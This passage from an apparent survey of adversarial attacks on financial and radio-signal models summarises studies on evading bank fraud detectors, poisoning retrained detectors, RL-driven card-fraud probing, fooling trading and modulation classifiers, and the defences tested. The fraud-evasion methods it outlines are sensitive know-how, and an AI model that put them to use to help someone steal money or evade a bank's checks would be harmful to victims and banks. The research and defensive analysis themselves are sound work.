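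The attack would cost little money if it worked. On the first age dataset, appending one purchase changed between 80% and 99% of the model's predictions, and raising the limit on the purchase amount from 300 to 100,000 made no consistent difference. These figures probably come from attacks that used the target model's weights, because four purchases chosen through a surrogate changed only 53% of the predictions on the same data.

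### A competition between attackers and defenders

In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) describe a competition in which 58 participants attacked a recurrent network that predicts loan defaults. Participants could change up to ten of a client's 300 transactions, and each new amount had to be within the usual range for its merchant code. This is easier than appending purchases, because participants could change any part of the history.

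In the first phase, the participants had the network's weights. The best attack lowered its AUC from about 0.69 to about 0.25, so the network usually ranked clients who repaid as riskier than clients who defaulted. In the second phase, the ten best attackers attacked unseen models built by the ten best defenders. Their attacks lowered the AUC by only about 0.05 on average.

Zaytsev and colleagues later tested some of the leading attacks and defences against one another. The table gives the AUC of four targets. Boosted trees are decision trees built one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it.

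| Target | No attack | Ten random changes | Attack computed on the network | Attack computed on the boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| The network, averaged over random parts of the history | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Boosted trees | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| The same boosted trees and a second set | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Attacks hardly transferred between the network and the trees. They lowered the AUC by 0.01 or 0.02, about as much as random changes did. The only other model that an attack affected strongly was the combination of two sets of trees, which included the trees on which the researchers had computed the attack.

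The defence in the second row runs the network on nine random selections of 90% of the client's transactions and averages the outputs. Its result is more surprising, because an attack that badly damaged the original network had almost no effect on the averaged version. The attack must have depended on the exact arrangement of the transaction history, much as an attack on a photograph can depend on the exact position of a pixel.

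Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that keeping the model secret is the most effective defence, and they estimate that participants needed about two weeks to break a model once they had its weights. Their results support keeping the type of model secret as well as its weights. Fursov and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network on other clients, and the purchases they chose with it still changed more than half of the default model's answers. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and measures.

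A bank can also filter out transactions that an attacker has probably altered. The winning defence did this and then applied an ensemble of boosted trees to the remaining transactions. Its AUC was 0.75 without an attack and at least 0.71 under every attack in the comparison.

### Features that depend on earlier payments

A bank's fraud detector usually compares each payment with the customer's earlier ones. It uses features, such as the monthly average, that an attacker cannot set directly.

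Suppose a customer has made four payments this month, totalling 400 euros, and a thief then sends 2,500 euros from the account. The detector reads an amount of 2,500, a monthly count of 5, a total of 2,900 and an average of 580. A gradient attack might lower the average to 300 and leave the other features unchanged, but no payment can produce that record. An average of 300 over five payments means a total of 1,500, so the thief could send only 1,100 euros. Each payment also changes the features of the next one.

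Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, avoided this problem by starting with a payment that a thief could really send. Their attacker calculates the features the payment would produce and submits it only if a surrogate detector accepts it. The attacker chooses the amount in advance, then looks for a good time to pay. The features change just after one of the customer's earlier payments, and again just after that payment drops out of the past hour, day, week or month, so these are the promising times. The attack needs no gradient and shares little with the image method except the surrogate.

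The researchers used two sets of real transfers from one banking group, about 550,000 from 2012–13 and 470,000 from 2014–15. They removed any frauds and added artificial ones modelled on common schemes. They trained the detectors on the newer data. In the black-box test, the surrogate was a random forest trained on the older data with different features.

Even a black-box attacker needs the old bank records, a month of the victim's payment history and the ability to send money from the victim's account. Carminati and colleagues assume that malicious software on the victim's device could provide the last two.

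The simulations covered three plans: twenty payments of 2,500 euros per victim, ten of 10,000, or five of 15,000. The table gives the range of results across these plans. The bank itself used BankSealer. The active-learning system combines a search for unusual payments with feedback from analysts.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds caught | Attacker's payments that passed | Victims for whom the bank noticed the attack |
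|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost | 94% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning | 90% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 12% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The abstract gives an evasion rate of 60% to 100%, but the highest figures come from detectors that already performed poorly. BankSealer missed 88% of ordinary frauds, so the attack caused few additional misses. The random forest normally missed only about 4%, and the surrogate attack raised that rate substantially.

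Even so, the attack on the random forest was risky, because a thief who sends several payments needs all of them to pass. On the third plan, the surrogate approved about 3.5 of the five payments per victim. If each of those had an independent 62% chance of passing, all would have passed for about 19% of the victims. The actual figure was 32%, which suggests that some customers were easier to imitate than others. Carminati and colleagues consider these odds too poor for a real criminal.

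Knowing more about the bank hardly helped unless the attacker knew everything. With the bank's own training data, 57% to 59% of the payments passed the random forest, and with its exact features, 52% to 65% did. With full knowledge, 100% passed by construction, because the attacker's copy is identical to the bank's detector. However, this copy also rejects more payments. Against the random forest, it approved only 31% to 39% of those the attacker wanted to make.

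The researchers also tested the gradient method used on images, leaving aside whether any real payment could produce the altered features. They computed the attack on a neural network and then tried the altered frauds on a random forest trained on the same data and features. The attack fooled the network on 99.3% of the frauds and the forest on 16.1%. The forest's rate is far below the 94% in the credit-card study, but that figure was calculated over a much narrower set of cases. Searching among real payments was more successful than changing features by gradient, although the two tests used different frauds and detectors.

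### Frauds that enter the training data

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), some of the same researchers later studied what happens when a bank retrains its detector. The bank records an undetected fraud as a legitimate payment, so the next version of the detector learns from it and may be less likely to flag similar payments. This is a poisoning attack, but each fraudulent payment must first evade the current detector, so the attacker again uses a surrogate to choose them.

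Paladini and colleagues simulated eight weeks of attacks on thirty customers. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the surrogate rejected about nine in ten candidate payments. Between 49% and 83% of the remaining payments passed the bank's detector, depending on the detector and the attacker's plan. The bank eventually protected 53% to 91% of the victims, but often after the attacker had stolen large sums. The average total stolen ranged from about 42,000 to 388,000 euros.

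The stolen sums grew by 21% to 128% a week. The attack is designed to raise the amounts as it proceeds, so it is unclear how much of this growth came from corrupted training data. The results were also much the same whether the bank retrained every week or every two weeks.

Their defence is a form of adversarial training that avoids impossible records. The bank alters genuine payments in ways a thief could, then adds those that its detector misses to the training data, labelled as fraud. This almost stopped the limited-knowledge attacks on XGBoost and protected at least 96% of the customers covered by the random forest. False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, and losses occasionally increased with the active-learning detector.

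### Learning from each stolen card

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, doubt that many card thieves could use a surrogate. Labelled fraud data is hard to obtain, and infecting a victim's device takes much more work than stealing or cloning a card. Some banks also use the history of the payment terminal, which malicious software on the victim's phone would not reveal.

An attacker might instead learn from the bank's responses. The usual methods for images do this by sending many harmless queries before the real attack, but a card thief cannot, because every query is an attempted fraud and a refusal may make the card unusable. The thief has to balance trying new kinds of payment (exploration) against repeating what has worked (exploitation).

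FRAUD-RLA handles this balance with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. It divides a transaction into three parts:

x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩

The thief controls x_c, such as the amount, and knows x_k, such as fixed details of the card, but does not know x_u, which includes the features that the bank calculates from earlier payments. For each card, the program reads x_k and calculates an average and a spread for each value in x_c. It draws the values at random from these distributions and submits the payment. The reward is 1 if the bank accepts the payment and 0 if it refuses. The program then makes similar choices more likely after a success and less likely after a failure. As the spread narrows, the program explores less and mostly repeats itself.

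This attack needs no surrogate, no gradient of the detector and no original payment to modify. It is also not designed to keep changes small. Lunghi and colleagues report that it was effective against two detection systems on three datasets.

The program earns the same reward for an accepted payment of one euro as for one of a thousand, so it could succeed by learning to make payments too small to be worth much to the thief. The thief also needs enough stolen cards to train the program, and the bank may update its detector while the program is learning.

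### Foundation models as ready-made surrogates

Attackers who have some data may no longer need to train a surrogate. A tabular foundation model has already learned from many artificial tables. Its user supplies labelled records, called the context, and the model classifies new records by comparing them with the context, without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, as surrogates for attacks on Lending Club loans.

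The attack combines the gradient method that repairs each record with the slower genetic search for altered records. For loans that a lender should refuse, the table gives the percentage that each target still recognised as such. VIME, TabNet, RLN, TabTransformer and STG are neural networks.

| Target | No attack | Attack computed on TabPFNv2 | Attack computed on TabICL | Attack computed on VIME |
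|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 64.6 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 6.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 32.7 | 36.8 | 10.2 |
| RLN | 68.1 | 24.7 | 32.9 | 7.6 |
| TabNet | 67.5 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 9.3 |
| VIME | 67.1 | 47.5 | 55.5 | 2.8 |
| TabTransformer | 70.2 | 50.2 | 56.1 | 14.1 |
| STG | 66.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, these attacks transfer to tree models and, to a lesser extent, to deep networks. On the loan data, this holds for VIME, TabTransformer and STG, but RLN fell further than either tree model, and TabNet fell about as far when the surrogate was TabPFNv2.

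Foundation models were convenient surrogates, but attacks computed on VIME did far more damage to every target except STG. They even fooled the random forest more often than a direct attack, after which the forest still recognised 27.5% of the bad loans. The direct attack had to rely on the slower search because a forest has no gradient. VIME is a neural network, and using its gradient produced altered loans that the search had missed.

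Attacks computed on a neural network barely affected decision trees in the competition but defeated the trees trained on these loans, which matters for banks that use such models. The boosted trees in the competition used about 400 totals and averages calculated from a client's transactions, while the loan trees used the same 28 fields as the surrogate. The loan attack also had a large perturbation budget of 0.5 on rescaled fields. Either difference could explain the result, and nobody has tested them separately.

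The loan results also depend on shared data. One target, TabPFNv2, normally recognised 59.6% of the bad loans. Attacks built on a surrogate of the same type cut this to 9.2% when the surrogate had exactly the same context as the target, to 32.6% when its context was a different selection from the same collection, and to 46.0% when it had only a tenth of the target's records. An outsider would be lucky to have even a different selection, since it requires thousands of labelled loans from the same lender.

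### Real orders under a capital limit

Attacks on trading models differ from those on credit and fraud models because anyone with a brokerage account can add to the data that trading models use. Many of these models read the order book, an exchange's list of outstanding offers to buy and sell shares at each price. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum et al., 2020) considers an attacker who places orders to mislead other traders' models.

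The attacker can add to the number of shares on offer but cannot remove other people's orders or enter a false price. Each order must be for a whole number of shares, and a limit on capital replaces the perturbation budget. If the limit is $10,000 and a share costs $50, the attacker can order anything from 1 to 200 shares. If a share costs $3,000, the attacker can order only one, two or three. If the order computed from the gradient is 1.4 of these shares, rounding it to one removes more than a quarter of the change.

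A trading model reads a series of snapshots of the order book, so the attacker must work out which snapshots would contain each added order. An order may stay in the book for many snapshots, but it disappears once another trader accepts it. Goldblum and colleagues therefore built a simple simulation that follows each order from one snapshot to the next. The simulation is differentiable, so the attacker can compute how a small change in an order would affect the model's later forecast.

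The survey *When AI Meets Wall Street* also reports that, in this study, a standard neural network was easier to fool than a linear model, although it was more accurate on normal data. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, resisted attacks computed on their own gradients but were highly vulnerable to attacks transferred from other models. The survey attributes this to gradient masking, in which a model's gradient gives the attacker little useful direction even though small harmful changes to the input exist. Another model's gradient can still point towards those changes, much as VIME's did for the random forest.

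The survey misreports some of the papers it covers. It attributes the order-book study to "Battista et al.", and it credits Fursov and colleagues with an attack on Google's share price that does not appear in their paper on transaction records. The LSTM result therefore deserves less weight than the results above, although it is plausible, since researchers have found gradient masking in many image models.

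### Copying a trading agent

According to the survey, Piazza and colleagues attacked agents that had learned through reinforcement learning when to buy and sell bitcoin for dollars. They trained a copy to imitate an agent's observed decisions, then used FGSM and other image attacks on the copy to compute altered inputs. These inputs significantly reduced the original agent's performance, even when the copy had learned from incomplete records of the agent's behaviour.

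The agents were most sensitive to changes in the latest market data. The attacks reduced an agent's wealth but did not always reduce its total reward, the score it had learned to maximise, so someone who monitored only that score might not notice the loss.

To copy an agent, an attacker must know which trades it made and what data it had at the time. Exchanges do not normally publish who placed each order, so an outsider might struggle to collect this information. The attacker must also change what the agent reads, either by tampering with its data feed or by trading enough to move the market. An attack that alters the numbers directly does not show how much such trading would cost.

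## Attacks on models that classify radio signals

Anyone with a transmitter can add to what a radio receiver picks up, so an attacker can reach a radio model's input without breaking into the device. But the attacker has little control over how the perturbation arrives, because it weakens and changes shape on its way through the air and the receiver adds noise. Most of the attacks below target networks that identify a signal's modulation. Researchers have also attacked networks that recognise individual transmitters, and systems in which neural networks replace both the transmitter and the receiver.

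### Signals, modulation and decibels

A transmitter sends data by varying a radio wave. The receiver measures the wave at regular intervals and records two numbers each time, the in-phase value (I) and the quadrature value (Q), so a stretch of signal becomes a list of pairs. Each pair can be plotted as a point, with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical axis. The point's distance from the origin is the strength of the wave, and its direction from the origin is the phase, the wave's position in its cycle.

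Modulation is the rule that turns bits into points. BPSK, the simplest scheme here, uses two opposite points and sends one bit with each. QPSK uses four points to send two bits at a time, and 16-QAM uses sixteen to send four. A scheme with more points sends more data with each one, but the points lie closer together, so less noise is enough to make the receiver decode one as another.

Two radios that work together normally agree on the modulation in advance. A classifier is useful to a listener without such an agreement, such as a spectrum monitor or a military eavesdropper, who must identify the modulation before trying to recover the bits. Many studies use RML2016.10a, a public collection of 220,000 simulated signals in 11 modulations. Each signal consists of 128 pairs of values.

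Radio engineers compare powers in decibels (dB). The perturbation-to-signal ratio is

10 × log₁₀(power of the perturbation / power of the signal)

A perturbation with a tenth of the signal's power has a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −10 dB. At −13 dB it has about a twentieth of the power, and at −20 dB a hundredth. Power grows with the square of the wave's height, so a perturbation at −10 dB is still about 32% as high as the signal. If the signal is 10 dB stronger than the background noise, this perturbation is as strong as the noise.

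### A universal perturbation for radio

The first attack by Sadeghi and Larsson computes a separate perturbation for each signal. When the perturbation was as strong as the background noise, it fooled the target network every time. But the attacker must know the network's weights and the exact signal the receiver is about to get. The attacker must also time the transmission so that each value of the perturbation lines up with the signal value it was computed for.

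Sadeghi and Larsson built a universal perturbation, which an attacker can use without knowing the signal. They computed the gradient of the loss for a sample of signals, scaled the gradients to the same length, and used principal component analysis to find the direction that accounts for most of their variation. The perturbation is a step in that direction. With 50 signals, this took 0.3 seconds and caused more misclassifications than the method Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had designed for photographs, which took 20 to 30 seconds. At −10 dB, the perturbation halved the network's accuracy, while ordinary jamming noise of the same power reduced it much less.

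The universal perturbation also needs no synchronisation. Sadeghi and Larsson shifted it by a random number of positions, moving the values that fell off the end back to the start, and it worked nearly as well. Many perturbations would fail after such a shift. For example, if a perturbation alternates between +1 and −1, shifting it by one position reverses every sign, so it pushes the network towards the right answer. The target was a convolutional network, which detects the same patterns at every position, and this may partly explain why the shifted perturbation still worked.

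Finally, they computed the perturbation on a surrogate, a fully connected network, and shifted it at random. The shifted perturbation did about as much damage as an unshifted one computed on the target itself. This is unusually good transfer between different architectures. However, as Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019) point out in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, the attacker had all of the target's training data.

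Other early work also found that attacks transfer. In *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Qadir and Al-Fuqaha (2019) trained a surrogate on a target model's outputs for a set of signals, much as Papernot and colleagues had done with images. They report a 60% drop in performance for both a convolutional and a recurrent target. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) found that adversarial examples computed on a neural network also fooled conventional classifiers.

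The results of Usama and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest. They altered stored signals without sending them over a radio channel, and they tested the target model only on examples that had already fooled the surrogate. Their attacker could also query the target for labels, but an eavesdropper running that model would have no reason to provide them.

### What happens to a perturbation on the way

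Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, added the path between attacker and receiver. They describe the received signal as

r = Hₜx + Hₐδ + n

Here x is the legitimate signal, δ is the perturbation and n is the noise. Hₜ and Hₐ are the effects of the paths from the transmitter and the attacker, respectively. Each path scales every value and rotates it by some angle in the I/Q plane.

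The rotation changes the direction of the attack. If a small perturbation follows the gradient exactly and the path rotates every value by the same angle φ, the rise in the loss is multiplied by cos φ, just as it would be with a surrogate whose gradient is off by that angle. A rotation of 60 degrees therefore halves the effect. An attacker who knows nothing about the phase is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

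The path also weakens the perturbation. Kim and colleagues simulated power loss over distance, shadowing by obstacles, and Rayleigh fading, in which reflected copies of a wave reinforce or cancel one another. Under these conditions, Sadeghi and Larsson's signal-specific attack had almost no effect at low power, because they did not design it to account for the path.

An attacker who knows how the path changes a signal can compensate for it. For example, a perturbation might have two values that affect the loss equally, while the path passes the first at full strength and the second at a tenth. The attacker could send the second value ten times as strongly as the first, so that both arrive at the same strength. Almost all of the power then goes into the second value. With a total power of 2, both values arrive at about 0.14.

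The attacker can instead put most of the power where the path is strong, sending about (1.41, 0.14), which arrives as (1.41, 0.014). The received signal doesn't have the intended shape, but it raises the loss about five times as much as the first option. The second approach was also clearly better in Kim and colleagues' simulations.

They then gave the attacker less information. A universal perturbation computed with exact knowledge of the path did better than an attack that used the exact signal but only the typical behaviour of the path. This suggests that knowing the path matters more than knowing the signal. The path may also be harder to learn, because a receiver that only listens sends nothing the attacker could measure. A black-box version did about as well as one that used the target's weights and the same limited knowledge of the path, but its surrogate model had the same architecture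 as the target. The results come from simulation, although the title describes the attacks as "over-the-air".

Smaller disturbances can also weaken an attack. Flowers and colleagues simulated them with GNU Radio, a free toolkit for processing radio signals, and attacked the classifier using FGSM with full knowledge of the model. At −12 dB, a delay of four values, half the time it takes to send one point, raised the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Tuning the receiver off frequency by 0.1% of the sampling rate raised it by about 10 points. In one BPSK example, noise with half the power of the perturbation was enough to restore the correct answer on average.

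### Whether the intended receiver can still read the signal

An attacker who is also the transmitter avoids some of these problems. Flowers and colleagues consider a transmitter that adds a perturbation to its own signal so that an eavesdropper's classifier misidentifies the modulation. Because the perturbation and the signal travel together, their timing always matches. But the perturbation also reaches the intended receiver, which is not equipped to remove it. The researchers therefore measure the bit error rate, the share of bits that the intended receiver gets wrong.

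As a baseline, Flowers and colleagues added the perturbation directly to the classifier's input. At −10 dB, FGSM pushed accuracy below the level of guessing. Random noise had to be 8 dB stronger, or about six times as powerful, to do the same. They also tested whether a longer input helps the attacker, as the linear argument about images suggests. Three versions of one network read 128, 256 or 512 pairs of values. The version with the longest input was the most accurate without an attack but the least accurate when the perturbation was stronger than −15 dB.

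For the intended receiver, the damage depends on how far apart the constellation points are. At an average signal power of 1, the two BPSK points are 2 apart, while neighbouring 16-QAM points are only 0.63 apart. A perturbation at −10 dB shifts a value by about 0.32, which is halfway to the next 16-QAM point. The receiver's filter averages several values for each point, which removes some of this shift, but the margin is small.

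In simulations with BPSK and little noise, a perturbation at −4 dB reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to about zero without noticeably raising the bit error rate. With more noise, the transmitter needed about 2.5 times as much power (4 dB more) to keep its original error rate. With 16-QAM, the same perturbation corrupted about 16% of the bits even without noise and often harmed the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

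Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, simulated the same idea with eight modulations and an error-correcting code, which adds extra bits so the receiver can correct some errors. Their perturbation had about 7% of the signal's power, or −11.5 dB. With little background noise, it reduced the eavesdropper's average accuracy from 87% to 33%. Random changes of the same size barely lowered its accuracy.

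Accuracy fell much more for some modulations than for others. It fell from 99% to 2% for 8PSK, which uses eight phases, and from nearly 100% to 7% for QPSK, but only to 76% for BPSK. Flowers and colleagues found BPSK easy to hide, but their strongest perturbations had more than five times as much power relative to the signal, which may explain the difference. In the main trade-off test of Hameed and colleagues, the code corrected every error for BPSK and QPSK but left many errors for 64-QAM.

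They also computed the perturbation on a separately trained network with the same architecture as the eavesdropper's. It worked about as well as the white-box version at medium noise levels, but not as well when the signal was clearer.

Even a successful attack of this kind may only delay an eavesdropper. Someone who has recorded the signal and suspects a trick could try to decode it with each common modulation in turn.

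### A test over a physical channel

In *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022) sent perturbations between software-defined radios, which process signals in software. They prepared one perturbation for each modulation. It does not depend on the data being sent or on exact timing, so a radio can add it in real time. The perturbations remained effective over the physical channel, including when a separate device transmitted them, so a nearby device could transmit them for a simple radio that cannot alter its own waveform.

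| Study | What lies between the perturbation and the classifier | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Larsson | Nothing | Simulation |
| Flowers and colleagues | Noise, errors in timing and frequency | Simulation |
| Hameed and colleagues | Noise | Simulation |
| Kim and colleagues | Fading, distance, obstacles, noise | Simulation |
| Sandler and colleagues | A physical channel | Real radios |

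The real-radio test shows that these perturbations can exist outside a computer. But it assumes a cooperative transmitter, whose modulation is known, so the perturbation can be chosen to match. Someone attacking a stranger's signal would first have to identify its modulation.

### Transfer from time to frequency

A receiver can also represent a signal by its frequencies. The discrete Fourier transform converts the 128 pairs of values into 128 new pairs, each showing how strongly one frequency is present. The transform loses no information, so a perturbation of the original values always changes the input to a classifier that uses frequencies, though it may not fool the classifier.

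In *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021) trained two versions of each of four networks, one on the signal's original values over time and one on its frequencies. They used four modulations from RML2016.10a and four from a second dataset, with little noise and no channel between the attacker and the receiver. On RML2016.10a, an FGSM attack at −13 dB reduced the accuracy of the convolutional network trained on values over time from 99% to 39%, but left the version trained on frequencies at 89.5%.

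Other combinations gave less protection. The table shows accuracy on the second collection at −8 dB. With no attack, every network was at least 98% accurate, and guessing would give 25%. The attack was FGSM on the time versions and a multi-step form of FGSM on the frequency versions.

| Network | Time version, attacked directly | Frequency version, same attack | Frequency version, attacked directly | Time version, same attack |
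|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 52% | 71% | 43% | 64% |
| Convolutional | 44% | 87% | 62% | 74% |
| Recurrent | 54% | 86% | 68% | 75% |
| Convolutional and recurrent | 26% | 40% | 15% | 63% |

Every transferred attack did less damage than the direct one, but several still did a lot. The frequency version of the last network was right only 40% of the time under an attack computed on the time version. Sahay and colleagues conclude that attacks are "not directly transferable" between time and frequency. This is fair if it means that the attacks lose strength, but the networks are not immune to them.

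A network that takes frequencies as input can still be attacked. An attacker who knows or guesses that the receiver uses frequencies can compute the gradient on a frequency-based surrogate. The direct attacks in the table show that such networks also have their own weaknesses.

### Transfer between transformers

*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) reports good transfer between different architectures. All the networks were transformers, which weigh each part of the input against the others. The two surrogates differed from the target in size and in how they divided the signal into pieces. PGD attacks computed on either surrogate at −20 dB made an undefended target misclassify about 36% of the signals.

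Many of those errors probably had little to do with the attack. The target was still wrong about 21% of the time when the perturbations, computed on the smaller surrogate, were only a tenth as powerful, so the stronger attack added about 16 percentage points. A direct attack of the same strength, using the target's own weights, made it wrong about 63% of the time.

This conflicts less with the time-and-frequency results than it seems to. Attacks among deepfake detectors also transferred better when the surrogate and target had similar architectures, and here all the networks belonged to one family and read the same kind of input. However, transfer does not require a shared family. Sadeghi and Larsson computed a universal perturbation on a fully connected network, and it also worked on a convolutional one.

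### Wi-Fi signals that reveal what people are doing

People moving around a room change how Wi-Fi signals travel through it. A receiver measures these changes on dozens of frequencies at once, and a model can use the measurements to recognise activities such as walking or falling, or to identify a person by their gait. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) tested attacks on five kinds of neural network that do this. They used two sets of recordings, one from a laboratory and one from ordinary devices in homes and offices.

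The table gives the average percentage of successful attacks on activity recognition. The surrogate and target always had the same training data but different architectures.

| Perturbation-to-signal ratio | Laboratory, weights known | Laboratory, through a surrogate | Homes and offices, weights known | Homes and offices, through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40 dB | 3.0 | 0.1 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
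| −20 dB | 34.5 | 2.1 | 47.7 | 3.6 |
| −10 dB | 58.9 | 7.7 | 59.2 | 13.0 |
| −5 dB | 64.8 | 14.5 | 69.4 | 22.1 |

At −40 dB, where the perturbation has a ten-thousandth of the signal's power, transfer was close to zero. At −5 dB, where it has almost a third, transfer in the laboratory was still only 14.5%. The standard deviation was 10.5 percentage points, so some combinations of surrogate, target and settings did much better or worse than the average.

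The averages combine two kinds of attack. The first can change any measurement independently of the others, which a real radio wave cannot do. A reflection that changes the signal at one frequency and moment also changes it at neighbouring frequencies and just before and after. For the second kind, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes spread each perturbation over neighbouring frequencies, smoothed it over time and made it consistent across antennas. Averaged over all four power levels, these constraints cut the transfer rate from 8.8% to 3.5% in the laboratory and from 14.4% to 5.0% in homes and offices.

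A universal perturbation was more successful, fooling the activity models at −10 dB 59% of the time in the laboratory and 72% in homes and offices. With the physical constraints, these rates fell to 30% and 21%. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe this as a black-box attack, but their formula uses the gradient of the attacked model, so the attacker apparently needs that model's weights.

Attacks on the models that identify people almost never transferred. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is inherently more resistant than activity recognition, but the difference could also be due to how they defined success. Attacks on identification had to produce a particular wrong person, which is usually harder than causing any error, while any wrong activity counted as a success.

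They perturbed the measurements only after the receiver had extracted them. Their constraints only approximate what a transmitter could achieve, and they call a comparison with real wireless attacks an important next step.

### What the defences achieved

Since small shifts in time and frequency weaken many perturbations, Flowers and colleagues suggest that a receiver could classify several shifted versions of each signal and compare the results. The extra computation may be too much for small radios. This defense should also work less well against a universal perturbation that tolerates shifts.

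Sahay and colleagues used the poor transfer of attacks between time and frequency inputs as a defence. Their ensemble averages the predictions of convolutional networks, some with recurrent layers. Some networks take the signal's values over time as input and others take its frequencies, and all are trained on noisy copies of the signals. Under a multi-step attack at −10 dB, computed on a separate surrogate, an undefended network was right 22% of the time and the ensemble 91%. An ordinary ensemble, whose members shared one architecture and one kind of input, was right 26% of the time, so combining models helped little unless they differed.

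On the second collection of signals, the ensemble was only about as good as an existing defence that compresses each signal before classifying it. The tests also covered only attackers who did not know about the ensemble. An attacker who knew about it could build a similar one and compute a perturbation against all its members at once.

Zhang and colleagues wanted a defence for small devices, but adversarial training helped small transformers less than large ones. Under direct PGD attacks at −20 dB, a large network trained this way was 63% accurate and a small one 51%. They then trained the small network to imitate the large one's attention maps, which record how much weight it gives to each part of the signal. This raised the small network's accuracy to about 63%, although it has less than a third of the large network's parameters. Against attacks transferred from the smaller surrogate,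 its accuracy was 80%, compared with 63% for an undefended network.

Models that recognize activities from Wi-Fi signals remained inaccurate under attack even with defences. Against a strong direct attack at −10 dB, models with adversarial training averaged 36% accuracy on the laboratory recordings and 9% on those from homes and offices. With randomized smoothing, the averages were 29% and 23%. Laboratory accuracy varied widely between networks, with standard deviations of about 41 percentage points.

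Randomized smoothing also mathematically guarantees that the answer will not change under perturbations up to a certain size. For 82% of the laboratory activity recordings, the answer was correct and covered by this guarantee. That is far above the 29% accuracy under attack, presumably because the guarantee applies only to much smaller perturbations.

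## Whether an attack on a receiver can falsify a message

An attack on a modulation classifier changes how a receiver labels a signal but not the signal's content. Attacks on other parts of a receiver can do more than that, but "falsifying a message" can mean four different outcomes. Suppose a sensor at a waterworks radios "valve closed" to a control room.

- The receiver misidentifies the type of signal. An eavesdropper may then fail to read the message, but the control room already knows the modulation and still gets "valve closed".
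- The receiver decodes more bits wrongly. The message arrives garbled or not at all, so the attacker can delay or block it.
- The receiver decodes a message that the attacker chose, such as "valve open". The attacker can then influence what the control room does.
- The receiver accepts a false sender. The attacker can send "valve open" from their own radio, and the control room believes that it came from the sensor.

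Only a chosen message or a false sender amounts to fabrication. Most of the published experiments measure wrong labels or wrong bits.

### One neural network at both ends

Engineers normally design a radio's coding, modulation and decoding separately. In autoencoder communication, they train the transmitter and receiver together as one neural network. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, Sadeghi and Larsson (2019) attacked a small such system with 16 messages of four bits each. The transmitter's network turns a message into 14 numbers, sent as seven I/Q pairs. The channel adds noise, and the receiver's network classifies the noisy signal as one of the 16 messages.

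The receiver is therefore a classifier with 16 classes, so attacks designed for photographs apply to it. Since the attacker doesn't know which message is coming, one perturbation has to work for every possible message. Sadeghi and Larsson built this perturbation up over ten simulated transmissions, much as researchers build universal perturbations from photographs.

To test an attack without access to the target's weights, researchers computed perturbations on a fully connected autoencoder, selected those that still worked after a random shift in time, and used their main common direction against a convolutional autoencoder. In simulation, the attacks raised the block error rate, the share of messages decoded wrongly, by orders of magnitude. Random jamming of the same power raised it less.

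A conventional link with BPSK and a Hamming code, which adds three check bits to every four data bits, made fewer errors than the autoencoder at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of −6 dB. But Sadeghi and Larsson computed the perturbation on an autoencoder, so they did not test the worst attack on the conventional link. Even that attack would need at least 3/7 of the signal's power, or −3.7 dB, to make an ideal decoder choose the wrong message on its own, because any two messages in this code differ in at least three of the seven transmitted bits. At −6 dB, an error can happen only if noise also pushes the signal toward a wrong message.

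### The autoencoder attacks of 2026

*Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (Ho, Lang and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to search for perturbations. The algorithm combines and mutates candidates and keeps those that cause the most errors. When the attacker had the target's weights, a perturbation at −2 dB made the receiver decode about 20% of messages wrongly, compared with about 0.9% for jamming.

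The black-box attacker knows how many bits each message has, how many I/Q pairs carry it and what kind of channel it crosses, which is enough to train surrogate autoencoders. The attacker doesn't know the target's architecture or weights and cannot query it. A perturbation at −6 dB, computed on one fully connected autoencoder, raised the error rate of a convolutional one from about 2.4% to 8.7%. It raised the error rates of three other fully connected autoencoders from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.0%.

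These increases are relative to a link with no interference. Ordinary jamming at −6 dB would also cause errors, so this test does not show how much of the damage came from the calculated pattern. The pattern may not matter much here. When noise is equally strong in every direction, rotating all 16 signals together leaves the error rate unchanged, so two autoencoders trained separately may well end up with differently rotated signals. A direction that harms one would then have no special effect on the other.

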